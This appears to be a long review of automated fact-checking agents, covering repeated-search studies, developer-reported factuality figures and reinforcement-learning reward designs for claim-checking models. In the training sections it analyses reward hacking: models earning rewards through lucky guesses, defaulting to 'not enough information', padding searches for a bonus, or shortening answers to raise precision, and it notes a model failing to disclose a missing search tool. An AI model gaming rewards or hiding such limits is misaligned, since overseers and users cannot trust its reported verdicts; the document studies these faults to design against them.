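1. **Run the agent normally** and record whether the decisive page appears in its results. If it doesn't, the queries or the search engine need work.
2. **Put the decisive page first.** If the agent doesn't open it, the software could open the top results automatically and pass on the relevant text.
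3. **Supply the decisive passage, with and without the draft's answer.** If the model is right only without the draft, it should answer the question from the evidence before it sees the draft.
4. **Supply the passage, with and without the search tool.** If the agent finishes only without the tool, a separate model call without tools could make the final decision.

Pagadala and colleagues propose similar comparisons for search systems inside companies. They did not test the remedies, so a developer would need to rerun the failed test after each change.

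The scoring program needs testing as well. In one of the team's trials with another model, all 800 responses contained the right answer, but the program rejected those that ended with the source marker the prompt had asked for. The marker appeared more often when the prompt included a wrong hint, so the hint seemed to lower accuracy from 38.5% to zero. Reading a sample of the failures revealed the mistake.

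These four tests use only claims that the model got wrong, so they measure how often an agent repairs a wrong claim but not how often it damages a right one. A developer should add drafts that are already right, paired with passages about a nearby event or person, such as a passage about the end of construction for a claim about the opening. If the tests mix right and wrong drafts in the proportions expected in use, the results give a, r and d, and the formula shows whether revision is worth running.

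## When repeated search improves verdicts

A developer needs to know when repeated search improves verdicts enough to justify the extra searches. The clearest test, which few studies run in full, is to give one model the same claims with no search, one search, repeated search and gold evidence. The difference between one search and repeated search shows how much the loop helps, and the difference between repeated search and gold evidence shows how much better search could still help.

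### One model, four conditions

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran all four with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. In the single-search version, the judge received the three passages that best matched the words of the claim. The repeated-search version followed FIRE, in which the model either gives a verdict or asks for more evidence, but allowed only one further search, which returned eight passages.

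| Evidence given to the judge | AVeriTeC, right verdicts out of 63 | ClimateCheck, right verdicts out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| One search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Up to two searches | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

The agent got six more claims right than a single search did on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. These differences are too small to show much. How strong the evidence is depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which the study doesn't report. If the agent corrected six AVeriTeC verdicts and made none wrong that had been right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected seven and made one wrong, that probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The loss of two on ClimateCheck could easily be chance.

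The labels are also uncertain. When two language models reviewed 40 errors from across the study, both judged that 38% came from wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points, including the ClimateCheck result, as too small to interpret.

The model also asked for a second search on only 16 AVeriTeC claims and 17 ClimateCheck claims, so the results provide almost no evidence about how an agent would perform if it searched five or ten times.

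### Why one search did worse than none

The drop from 51 correct verdicts without search to 24 with one search is too large to be chance. Usmanova and colleagues attribute it to the search, since the same model did well with gold evidence. The facts needed to check an AVeriTeC claim are often scattered over several documents, and three passages may contain only some of them.

The drop may also be this large because Opus applied a strict definition of "supported". The study's prompts for other models defined it as evidence that directly confirms the claim. If Opus followed the same definition, it should have answered "not enough information" whenever the three passages were irrelevant. That answer is reasonable, but it counts as wrong if the annotators had found the claim true or false. Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model, improved from 64.0% to 70.8% with one search on a larger set of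 AVeriTeC claims. Opus is unlikely to be so much worse than Llama at reading evidence, so it probably applied a stricter standard.

The score without search may also overstate how well Opus would judge new claims. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and Opus may have learned some of those verdicts in training.

Searching again with the same word-matching tool is unlikely to help when a scientific paper doesn't use the words of the post being checked. This was the problem on ClimateCheck, where claims and their gold evidence had only 4.7% of their distinct words in common, about half the figure for AVeriTeC. For one post about the ice caps disappearing fast, the search returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature. Retrieved passages lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 53.9% to 34.5%.

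ClimateCheck's labels are also partly predictable from the wording of the claims. A simple classifier that saw only the claim was right 60.2% of the time. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest based on AVeriTeC, scored 37.0% even though it could search. A model that scores well on this test without evidence therefore doesn't necessarily know the science.

### Scientific claims that no single paper settles

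Repeated search did much better in a larger study. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases for *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* Each claim is one sentence, such as a statement that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. Its label gives the experts' conclusion from the literature, which may include papers that disagree.

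All the results below come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For one search, the model read the top five abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The ReAct and FIRE agents could take up to 20 steps. ProClaim, the researchers' own system, also searches repeatedly but stores its findings as a list of facts outside the model's context. The systems could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

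| Claims about | Number of claims | No search (%) | One search (%) | ReAct (%) | FIRE (%) | ProClaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 101 | 63 | 66 | 78 | 75 | 80 |
| Signalling between cells | 305 | 53 | 48 | 70 | 50 | 78 |
| Gene regulation | 125 | 21 | 60 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Planets around other stars | 102 | 7 | 36 | 55 | 70 | 66 |
| Excited states of atomic nuclei | 85 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 8 | 52 |

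The scores without search are low in the last three rows because the researchers had removed claims that a model could answer from memory. The first two rows, which together cover 406 claims, give a fairer comparison. There, the model judged about 55% of claims correctly without search, 52% with one search and 72% with the ReAct loop.

When the researchers instead gave the model one abstract that experts had cited for each claim, it judged 60% of the claims correctly. The agent did better than this with its own searches, although in most tests such gold evidence is the upper limit for any search. One paper often cannot show what a whole field has concluded, which is why searching helped here.

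Some of the agents' lead on the biology claims may come from a second search engine, PubMed, which the one-search version lacked. On the planet claims, every method used only Semantic Scholar, and ReAct still scored 55%, compared with 36% for the one-search version.

FIRE and ReAct failed in different ways on the claims about nuclei. Of the 85 claims, 77 were true. FIRE gave a definite verdict on 88% of them but was right on only 8%, so it must have rejected many true claims. Ai and colleagues saw the same tendency after single searches, when models refuted claims for lack of support. ReAct also scored poorly, but it answered "uncertain" for 71% of the claims. An editor would have damaged many true statements by acting on FIRE's verdicts but left most of them alone by acting on ReAct's.

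### Finding the papers and reading them

Repeated search can help by finding better papers or by helping the model make sense of them. Ai and colleagues separated these two effects on a sample of 200 claims, 40 from each database. They gave Sonnet the papers ProClaim had collected in a single call, with no further searching.

Sonnet was right on 65% of the claims when given the abstracts of these papers. It had averaged about 45% across the five databases when given five abstracts from a single search. The samples and the number of abstracts differ, but the gap suggests that repeated searching found better papers.

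The form of the evidence also affected the score. Full texts raised it from 65% to 70%, and ProClaim's extracted facts raised it to 77%. Each fact came with its source and a note on whether it supported or opposed the claim. The complete ProClaim loop also scored 77%, so a single reading of the facts did as well as the agent once the search was over.

A ReAct agent that kept everything in its context scored 60% on the same claims. Adding the same fact extraction raised its score only to 63%. A developer whose agent searches well but judges badly could therefore try saving the facts in a separate list and basing the final verdict on it. The team tested this only with its own system and on short scientific claims.

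### How much each extra search adds

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) directly varied how many searches an agent could make. The agent runs a ReAct loop and is shown how many searches remain. When none remain, the software removes the search tool, and the agent must answer with the information it has. They tested six models on about 500 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The last has harder questions that require following links between several Wikipedia articles.

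They conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off, but their results fit this pattern less clearly when averaged over the six models.

| Average accuracy of six models (%) | One search | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA | 56.1 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 34.4 |

Scores level off at three searches only on HotpotQA. On the other two collections, removing the limit added another 4.5 and 5.9 points. Some models gained far more, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which rose from 42.0% to 54.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Others got worse without a limit, including Qwen 3 14B, which fell from 69.4% to 64.5% on HotpotQA. Three searches is a reasonable starting limit, but developers should test higher ones on questions that need several linked facts.

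Part of the gain from a second search may come from a change in how models use their allowance of text rather than from new evidence. With one search, Gemma 3 27B answered 32.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly. When the researchers limited the length of its output but not its searches, it answered about 73% correctly. They suggest that models with a single search wrote long responses that used up their allowance.

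Better search results can also partly replace additional searches. On HotpotQA, with no limit on searches, matching by meaning as well as by keyword raised average accuracy by 6.4 points. Having a second model re-rank the top 100 results brought the total gain to 9.3 points. The strongest model, o4-mini, gained only 1.1 points from both changes together.

McCleary and Ghawaly tested their agents on questions rather than claims, and they didn't include a version that searched once and answered without a loop. Even their one-search agent wrote its own query and could decide when to answer. The study therefore shows what extra searches add to an agent, but it doesn't compare an agent with a simple search.

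Harder questions can make heavy searching look harmful. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of browsing questions about Korea, most models searched more on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, most likely because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. One model, A.X-4.0, searched less on the questions it got wrong, which suggests it gave up too early. The researchers also gave two models a larger search budget or a different search engine, but neither change helped consistently.

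Forcing an agent to keep searching doesn't seem to help much either. Ai and colleagues told ProClaim to use all four of its permitted rounds, and it was right on 65% of the 200 claims. When Sonnet 4.6 judged after each round whether the evidence was sufficient, ProClaim used fewer rounds and was right on about 76%. Stopping at random reached about 70%, though a five-point gap on 200 claims could be due to chance. A small classifier trained on other claims did best at 77%, and its lead over always using four rounds was statistically significant.

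### Political claims and existing fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers have often already checked a political claim and published their verdict on the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores of the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

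Without search, ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did little better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one scored lower than its ordinary counterpart. This fits the earlier finding that a model cannot make up for a missing fact by reasoning longer.

The effect of web search depended on the developer. With search, GPT-4o gained 0.50 and GPT-4o mini 0.35, but two Gemini models did worse. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, so they may have made little use of search. Each model used its provider's built-in search with the default settings, and the study didn't compare one search with several.

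The largest gains came from a curated database of PolitiFact article summaries. The system retrieved the summaries closest to each claim and gave them to the model. With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.89. Even the GPT models with web search gained another 0.16 to 0.24 from six summaries.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. Their test doesn't fully support this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so the model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. The web results have a similar problem, because GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of cases.

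Whether this counts as verification depends on what the user needs. If someone wants to know whether a viral claim is true, it helps to have an agent that finds a careful professional check, and a human researcher would look for one too. But the test measures agreement with PolitiFact, so an agent that copies PolitiFact's rating is marked correct even if PolitiFact made a mistake. The test also reveals little about how well an agent handles claims that nobody has checked, which include most statements in an AI-generated draft, such as the date a small-town bridge opened.

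An earlier experiment tried to remove this shortcut by deleting every PolitiFact result from the models' Google searches. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating, and let the models write their own queries. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still helped the models tell true from false. But accuracy on the six-point scale ranged from 0% to 86%. Other sites could have repeated PolitiFact's conclusions, so the experiment probably didn't remove every existing fact-check.

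A developer can test a checking agent first with the whole web and then with fact-checking sites blocked. The first score estimates how well the agent handles well-known claims, and the second is a better guide to how well it handles new ones.

### What developers report about leading models

The studies above mostly used models that are no longer the strongest. Developers publish factuality results for newer models, but those results rarely show what search contributes.

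OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the reported one. The difference was largest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The results also don't show how much either model benefits from browsing, because they only compare the two models with each other.

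OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. These rates probably measure how often the models make false statements about their own abilities, rather than factual errors in general. The same post describes a test of such statements in which Astra made them a third as often as Sol, and 4.2 is close to a third of 12.2.

The figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate had dropped to 2% and Sol's to 9.4% before both returned to their original values. Speaking of its metrics in general, OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes and normal variation between test runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card barely describes the hallucination test and doesn't give the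 number of test items.

In the post's browsing results, Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp and Sol scored 90.4%, so both can usually find facts that take a long search. But every BrowseComp question has an answer, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can recognise when there is nothing to find. A checking agent must also be able to do this, for example when a claim names a made-up designer of a bridge.

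OpenAI tested something closer to this by giving the models tasks that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable, and counting how often they failed to disclose this in their final answers. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. A user who isn't told that the tool was unavailable could mistake "not enough information" for the result of a real search.

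Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. If an agent searches only when it is unsure, a model that is more willing to answer from memory may search less and leave more of its own mistakes uncorrected.

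The 2025 FACTS Leaderboard has one score for questions that models answer with a search engine and another for questions they answer from memory. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. For example, a model might get 70% on the memory questions and 75% on the search questions. The difference is five points, but search added 55 points if the model would have got only 20% of the search questions right from memory, and took away five if it would have got 80% right. Measuring the effect of search requires giving the model the same questions with and without it.

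### When another search is worth paying for

The table below lists conditions under which repeated search is more or less likely to improve verdicts. Most rows are based on only one or two studies, so developers should treat them as hypotheses to test.

| Condition | Repeated search is more likely to help | Repeated search is less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the evidence is to find | The evidence is spread over several documents. On two sets of biology claims, Ai and colleagues found 72% accuracy with ReAct and 52% with one search. | The first search already finds the evidence, as it did in the small stores that Pavlíček and colleagues used. |
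| Claim type | The claim depends on several linked facts or on what a whole field has concluded. | The claim is a short encyclopedic statement. Pavlíček and colleagues found no gain on 714 Wikipedia claims. For well-known political claims, one good fact-check may be enough. |
| Model strength | The model doesn't know the answer but can use what it finds. On TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B gained 37.5 points between one search and three in the study by McCleary and Ghawaly. | The model already knows the answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.7% on the same questions with one search and 84.5% with three. |
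| Source quality | The collection contains reliable evidence, and the search tool can find it when the wording differs from the claim's. | The tool matches only words, and the claim and the evidence use different ones, as in the ClimateCheck test by Usmanova and colleagues. |
| Cost | The agent searches again only when the evidence is insufficient. In the same study, the model asked for a second search on 25% to 31% of claims. | The agent must use a fixed number of rounds on every claim. In the study by Ai and colleagues, this took more rounds and gave worse verdicts than letting a model decide when to stop. |

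## Training models to check claims and using their verdicts as rewards

Most of the checking agents described so far follow instructions in a prompt, but developers can also train a model to search and judge. Some do this by imitation. The ReAct team, for example, fine-tuned small models on successful runs. In reinforcement learning, the model instead checks claims itself and receives rewards for the attempts that go well. What the reward measures matters because a model can learn to earn it without checking the claim properly.

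### Comparing several attempts at one claim

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant of it:

1. **Sample.** The model checks the same claim several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt is a trajectory, a complete run from the first thought to the verdict.
2. **Score.** A program gives each trajectory i a reward Rᵢ.
3. **Compare.** The program measures how far each reward lies from the group's average: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. The result, Aᵢ, is the trajectory's advantage.
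4. **Update.** Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in trajectories with a positive advantage more likely, and those in trajectories with a negative advantage less likely. It skips the search results, because the model didn't write them.

The last claim in the invented bridge draft is that the Velmere Bridge is 15 per cent longer than the Ostrin Bridge. Checking it requires two passages, one for each length, and the right verdict is "refuted". If three of four trajectories reach that verdict, and the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right trajectory then has an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all four had reached the same verdict, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

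Suppose one of the three correct trajectories found only one of the lengths and guessed the verdict. It gets the same +0.58 as a trajectory that found both lengths and did the division. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces the guess as strongly as the proper check. Lucky guesses are common because there are only three possible verdicts.

### Veri-R1: rewarding the evidence

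He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, address this by comparing the passages the model cites with the gold evidence. Their reward is:

R = L · w + E + F

L is 2 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if not. E is the number of gold passages the model cited, divided by the number of distinct passages in the cited and gold sets combined, so both missing and irrelevant passages lower it. The validity weight w reduces the reward for verdicts that are right by luck. It is 1 if the model cited all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims whose right verdict is "not enough information", w is always 1.

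The table shows both rewards for the four invented trajectories, all of which are correctly formatted. In the last one, the agent found both lengths but divided their difference by the wrong bridge's length.

| Verdict | Passages cited | Advantage, verdict-only reward | Veri-R1 reward | Advantage, Veri-R1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted (right) | Both lengths | +0.58 | 4.0 | +1.21 |
| Refuted (right) | Both lengths and two irrelevant pages | +0.58 | 3.5 | +0.73 |
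| Refuted (right) | One length | +0.58 | 1.5 | −1.21 |
| Supported (wrong) | Both lengths | −1.73 | 2.0 | −0.73 |

The lucky guess now has the lowest advantage of the four, below even the trajectory that found the evidence and miscalculated.

He and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, and allowed them three searches per claim. The claims came from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, two collections that include claims about numbers and claims that depend on several linked facts. The team first had GPT-4o check each claim with the evidence supplied, then kept the roughly 70% for which its label and evidence exactly matched the annotators'. This removes mislabelled claims, but probably some hard ones too.

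The table gives joint accuracy, the share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence. The imitation model learned from GPT-4o's reasoning. The model trained without searching had the same reward but received the evidence in its prompt.

| Joint accuracy (%) | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 16.9 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 46.3 |
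| Imitation | 16.3 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without searching | 19.2 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with searching | 28.9 | 31.7 | 49.1 | 38.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 14.2 | 15.0 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 26.6 | 24.7 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 59.3 |

Training with live searches worked best for both model families, including on the last three collections, which the models had not trained on. But verdicts improved much less than readers might assume from the table. On FEVER, joint accuracy rose by 30 points, while the share of right verdicts rose by only seven, from 62.8% to 69.6%. Most of the joint gain came from citing fewer unnecessary passages. When extra passages were allowed, the share of claims with the right verdict and all the gold evidence rose by only nine points. On SciFact and HOVER, the untrained 7B model still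 gave more right verdicts than the trained 3B one.

With the evidence term removed from the reward, Qwen's evidence score improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the validity weight, the share of its answers that cited all the gold evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps, which He and colleagues interpret as the model finding a shortcut.

Another shortcut is to answer "not enough information", which can earn the full verdict reward without any evidence. That makes it the easiest verdict to be rewarded for when a search is difficult. After training, Qwen's joint accuracy on EX-FEVER was 66.9% for claims with that label, 17.5% for supported claims and 10.7% for refuted ones. The scoring also didn't require complete evidence for "not enough information", so the gap may overstate how much the model favours that verdict. A reward based on gold evidence also penalises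 an agent for finding a good source the annotators missed. This matters little in a small fixed collection but would matter a great deal on the open web.

### OpenFC: rewarding efficient search

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to check claims on the live web, where no complete list of gold evidence exists. The agent can search Google and open pages, making up to 30 tool calls per claim. The software blocks professional fact-checkers' sites and any page published after the claim, so the agent can't copy an existing verdict.

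Training had two stages. In the first stage, a 30-billion-parameter search agent checked claims, and GPT-5.1 reviewed each step from the second onward before the software ran it. GPT-5.1 could revise faulty reasoning or a badly formed search, but it had no access to the correct verdict. The team kept 4,361 trajectories that ended in the correct verdict after more than three tool calls and trained the Qwen model to imitate them.

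The second stage was reinforcement learning, with eight trajectories per claim. The team first had the model check each claim three times and dropped those it got right every time, since trajectories for these claims would seldom differ in reward. This left 7,483 claims. The reward was 1 for the right verdict, 0.05 for correct formatting, and a bonus of up to 0.15 for efficient tool use.

A trajectory with three or fewer calls gets no bonus, so the model gains nothing extra by stopping almost at once. For longer trajectories, the program uses the shortest successful one in the group with more than three calls as a reference and halves the bonus for every two calls above its length. If the reference used five calls, a trajectory with five or six gets the full 0.15, one with seven or eight gets 0.075, and one with nine or ten gets about 0.04. If the group has no such reference, no trajectory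 gets a bonus.

A model could exploit this by adding a pointless search to get from three calls to four. As Wang and colleagues write the formula, a trajectory with a wrong verdict can also earn the bonus if another trajectory in its group succeeded. These flaws do limited damage because the bonus is small and a right verdict is always worth more. A larger problem is that no part of the reward checks whether the evidence supports the verdict, so a lucky guess after five irrelevant searches earns the maximum.

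When a search fails because of a network fault, training skips the tokens of that tool call so that the model isn't penalised for a reasonable search. Training also multiplies the advantages by 1.2 for claims with conflicting evidence and by 1.5 for claims without enough information, because Wang and colleagues consider these cases harder.

The next table shows average accuracy on the three collections that supplied OpenFC's training claims (AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++, which contains claims about numbers) and on three that it never trained on. None of the test claims were used in training.

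| Accuracy (%) | Collections used in training | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| OpenFC after imitation | 66.6 | 48.9 |
| OpenFC after reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| MiroThink, a 30-billion-parameter search agent | 71.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own search tool | 73.8 | 56.1 |

OpenFC beat GPT-5.4 with search by ten points on collections of claims like those it trained on, but by less than one point on the new collections. Matching a much larger model on the new collections is still a good result for a model this small. Some of what OpenFC learned may be the annotators' habits, such as how they treat partly true statistics.

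In the ablations, rewarding only the verdict and the format raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% after imitation to 71.6%. But macro-F1, which counts rare verdicts as much as common ones, fell from 46.5 to 37.8, apparently because the model had learned to favour the common verdicts. On ClaimPlus, one of the new collections, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 52.5%. Adding the tool bonus and the extra weight for the two harder verdicts raised macro-F1 on AVeriTeC to 52.2 and accuracy on ClaimPlus to 65.6%. The team ran each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

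Reinforcement learning also made the searches less repetitive, with exact repeats falling from 8.3% to 0.2% of queries on QuanTemp++. But the trained model seldom gives the verdict "not enough information" when it should. It correctly labelled only 11% of such claims in AVeriTeC and 6% in Climate-FEVER, a collection of climate claims, though it did better on the other two collections with that label. An agent like this may well give a firm verdict on who designed the Velmere Bridge even if it lacks the evidence.

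### Paying for evidence only after a right answer

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, combined the two payments differently. Their agent examines posts that contain an image and text, and decides whether a post is genuine or, if not, whether the problem is a false text, a manipulated image or a mismatch between them. The reward is:

R = 0.3V + 2S + 2S · E + 0.3F

V is 1 if the agent correctly says whether the post is real or fake, S is 1 if it identifies the source of the problem, E is the overlap between cited and reference evidence, and F is 1 for correct formatting. Since S multiplies E, evidence adds nothing to the reward when the source label is wrong. This prevents the agent from being rewarded for good citations attached to a wrong conclusion, which Veri-R1 allows. However, lucky answers get a larger share of the maximum reward than in Veri-R1. A correctly formatted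 right answer with no relevant evidence gets 2.6 of 4.6 points, whereas a lucky "supported" or "refuted" in Veri-R1 gets 1 of 4.

Removing the evidence term lowered the accuracy of the source labels from 70.4% to 66.1%. Training had a much larger effect. Giving the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the nine tools lowered its accuracy from 34.3% to 26.0%. Training it to imitate 8,000 example runs raised accuracy to 59.6%. Imitating 2,000 more added almost nothing, but using those 2,000 for reinforcement learning instead raised accuracy to 70.4%.

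Another option is to reward each search. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a search a larger reward the more it raises the system's own estimate of how reliably the evidence settles the claim. This needs no gold evidence, but the agent depends on the estimator's judgement, and a persuasive false page can raise the estimate as much as a true one. *ToE* also rewards any change in the estimated truth of the claim, in either direction, so a search is also rewarded for finding a misleading page that changes a correct estimate.

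### Small models that guess instead of searching

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that small models search less than large ones, even though they know less. On HotpotQA, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 1.7 searches per question and often made up its answers, while the 32-billion version averaged three.

Training the small model to imitate the large one's successful runs helped only a little, because the large model sometimes answered from memory and the small one learned to do the same even though it lacked the knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every example in which the large model had relied on memory.

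| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA, F1 | Bamboogle, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| Trained on all successful runs | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Trained only on runs that always searched | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 32B, untrained | 3.02 | 60.3 | 73.1 |

F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. The researchers also let the models answer from memory the 5% of queries that the models were most confident about. This lowered the large model's score by 0.3 points and the trained small model's by 4.8. Searching only when the model is unsure, as FIRE does, may therefore suit a large model better than a small one.

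A very small model can also learn to search through reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters without a teacher. In the best run, its average exact-match score on seven question-answering tests rose from 9.2% to 35.2%.

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards in three runs each. After up to 180 training steps, rewarding only exact matches gave the worst result in every set of runs, averaging 27.1% against about 30.5% for the two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. This is probably because training compares the answers within a group, so a group with no exact match provides no training signal. Early in training, under 5% of answers matched exactly, and at that rate at least three quarters of groups of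 five would contain no match. They didn't record how often this happened, and one exact-match run partly caught up with longer training.

A wrong verdict can't get partial credit for sharing words with the correct one, so a checking agent that is usually wrong needs partial credit for something else, such as its evidence. Partial credit can also be misleading. One of the three rewards gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. In the longest set of runs, the model trained with it had the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training.

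### A judge that learns to run code

A trained checker can also judge the output of other models, either to pick the best of several answers or to provide the reward for training those models. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge, a judge that compares responses and can write and run Python while doing so. It learned from about 26,000 comparisons in which the better response was known.

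The judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong choice. For a right choice, it gets 1 if the format is correct and its code ran without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, it gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which discourages pointless tool use.

| Accuracy choosing between two responses (%) | PPE Correctness | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
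| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| TIR-Judge 8B, first taught by Gemini | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| TIR-Judge 8B, without a teacher | 75.7 | 68.9 |

PPE Correctness covers subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and IFBench tests whether responses follow instructions. Access to code did not help the untrained model on PPE Correctness and made it perform worse on IFBench.

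In one example, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, but it found lower-case letters in the second, so the judge chose the first. The text-only model counted 23 and 20, then chose the second response for having more.

A judge that can only run code can check a letter count but can't look up who designed a bridge. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several responses, the 8B TIR-Judge trained without a teacher scored close to Claude Opus 4 overall (73.4% against 76.5%) but well below it on the factual part (64.8% against 82.7%). Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to select answers and left its use in training other models to future work.

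### Factuality scores as rewards

For long answers, the reward can be a factuality score from a pipeline such as SAFE or VeriScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that if the score is precision, the share of claims that are supported, a model can raise it by saying less. Cutting the earlier example answer, with 40 supported claims out of 50, to its five safest claims would raise precision from 0.8 to 1 but remove most of what the reader wanted to know. According to the paper, many earlier studies found that training for precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers.

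Rewarding detail as well removes that incentive. With K set at 64, the same cut would lower SAFE's combined score, F1@K, from 0.70 to 0.14. But the model can then add true statements that have little to do with the question, so developers combine several reward terms. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a VeriScore reward that includes detail and relevance, along with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It also describes a binary reward based on checking the answer against retrieved text. If one error loses the binary reward, every extra claim is a risk, so this design may also encourage short answers.

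Cost is another obstacle. At the $0.49 per answer that Zhao and colleagues measured for SAFE, scoring eight answers to each of 64 questions would cost about $250 for a single training step. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids some of this cost by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training starts. It also adds a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length. A checklist is quick to apply, but it can't cover every statement a model might make.

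### When the checker makes mistakes

All these rewards contain errors, and whether the errors matter depends on their pattern. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures for a whole group of attempts.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached with correct results when up to 20% of groups were reversed. It lost two points at 30% and far more from 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. A small test on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, found no loss at 30%.

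The group comparison explains this tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to a random 20% of groups, the wrong updates cancel part of the right ones, and on average 60% of the original signal remains (1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6). Errors that affect attempts separately can change which attempt in a group looks best, and they appeared to do more harm. With 10% of results reversed separately, the best scores were 85 to 86, compared with 90 for correct results, though these settings had only two runs each.

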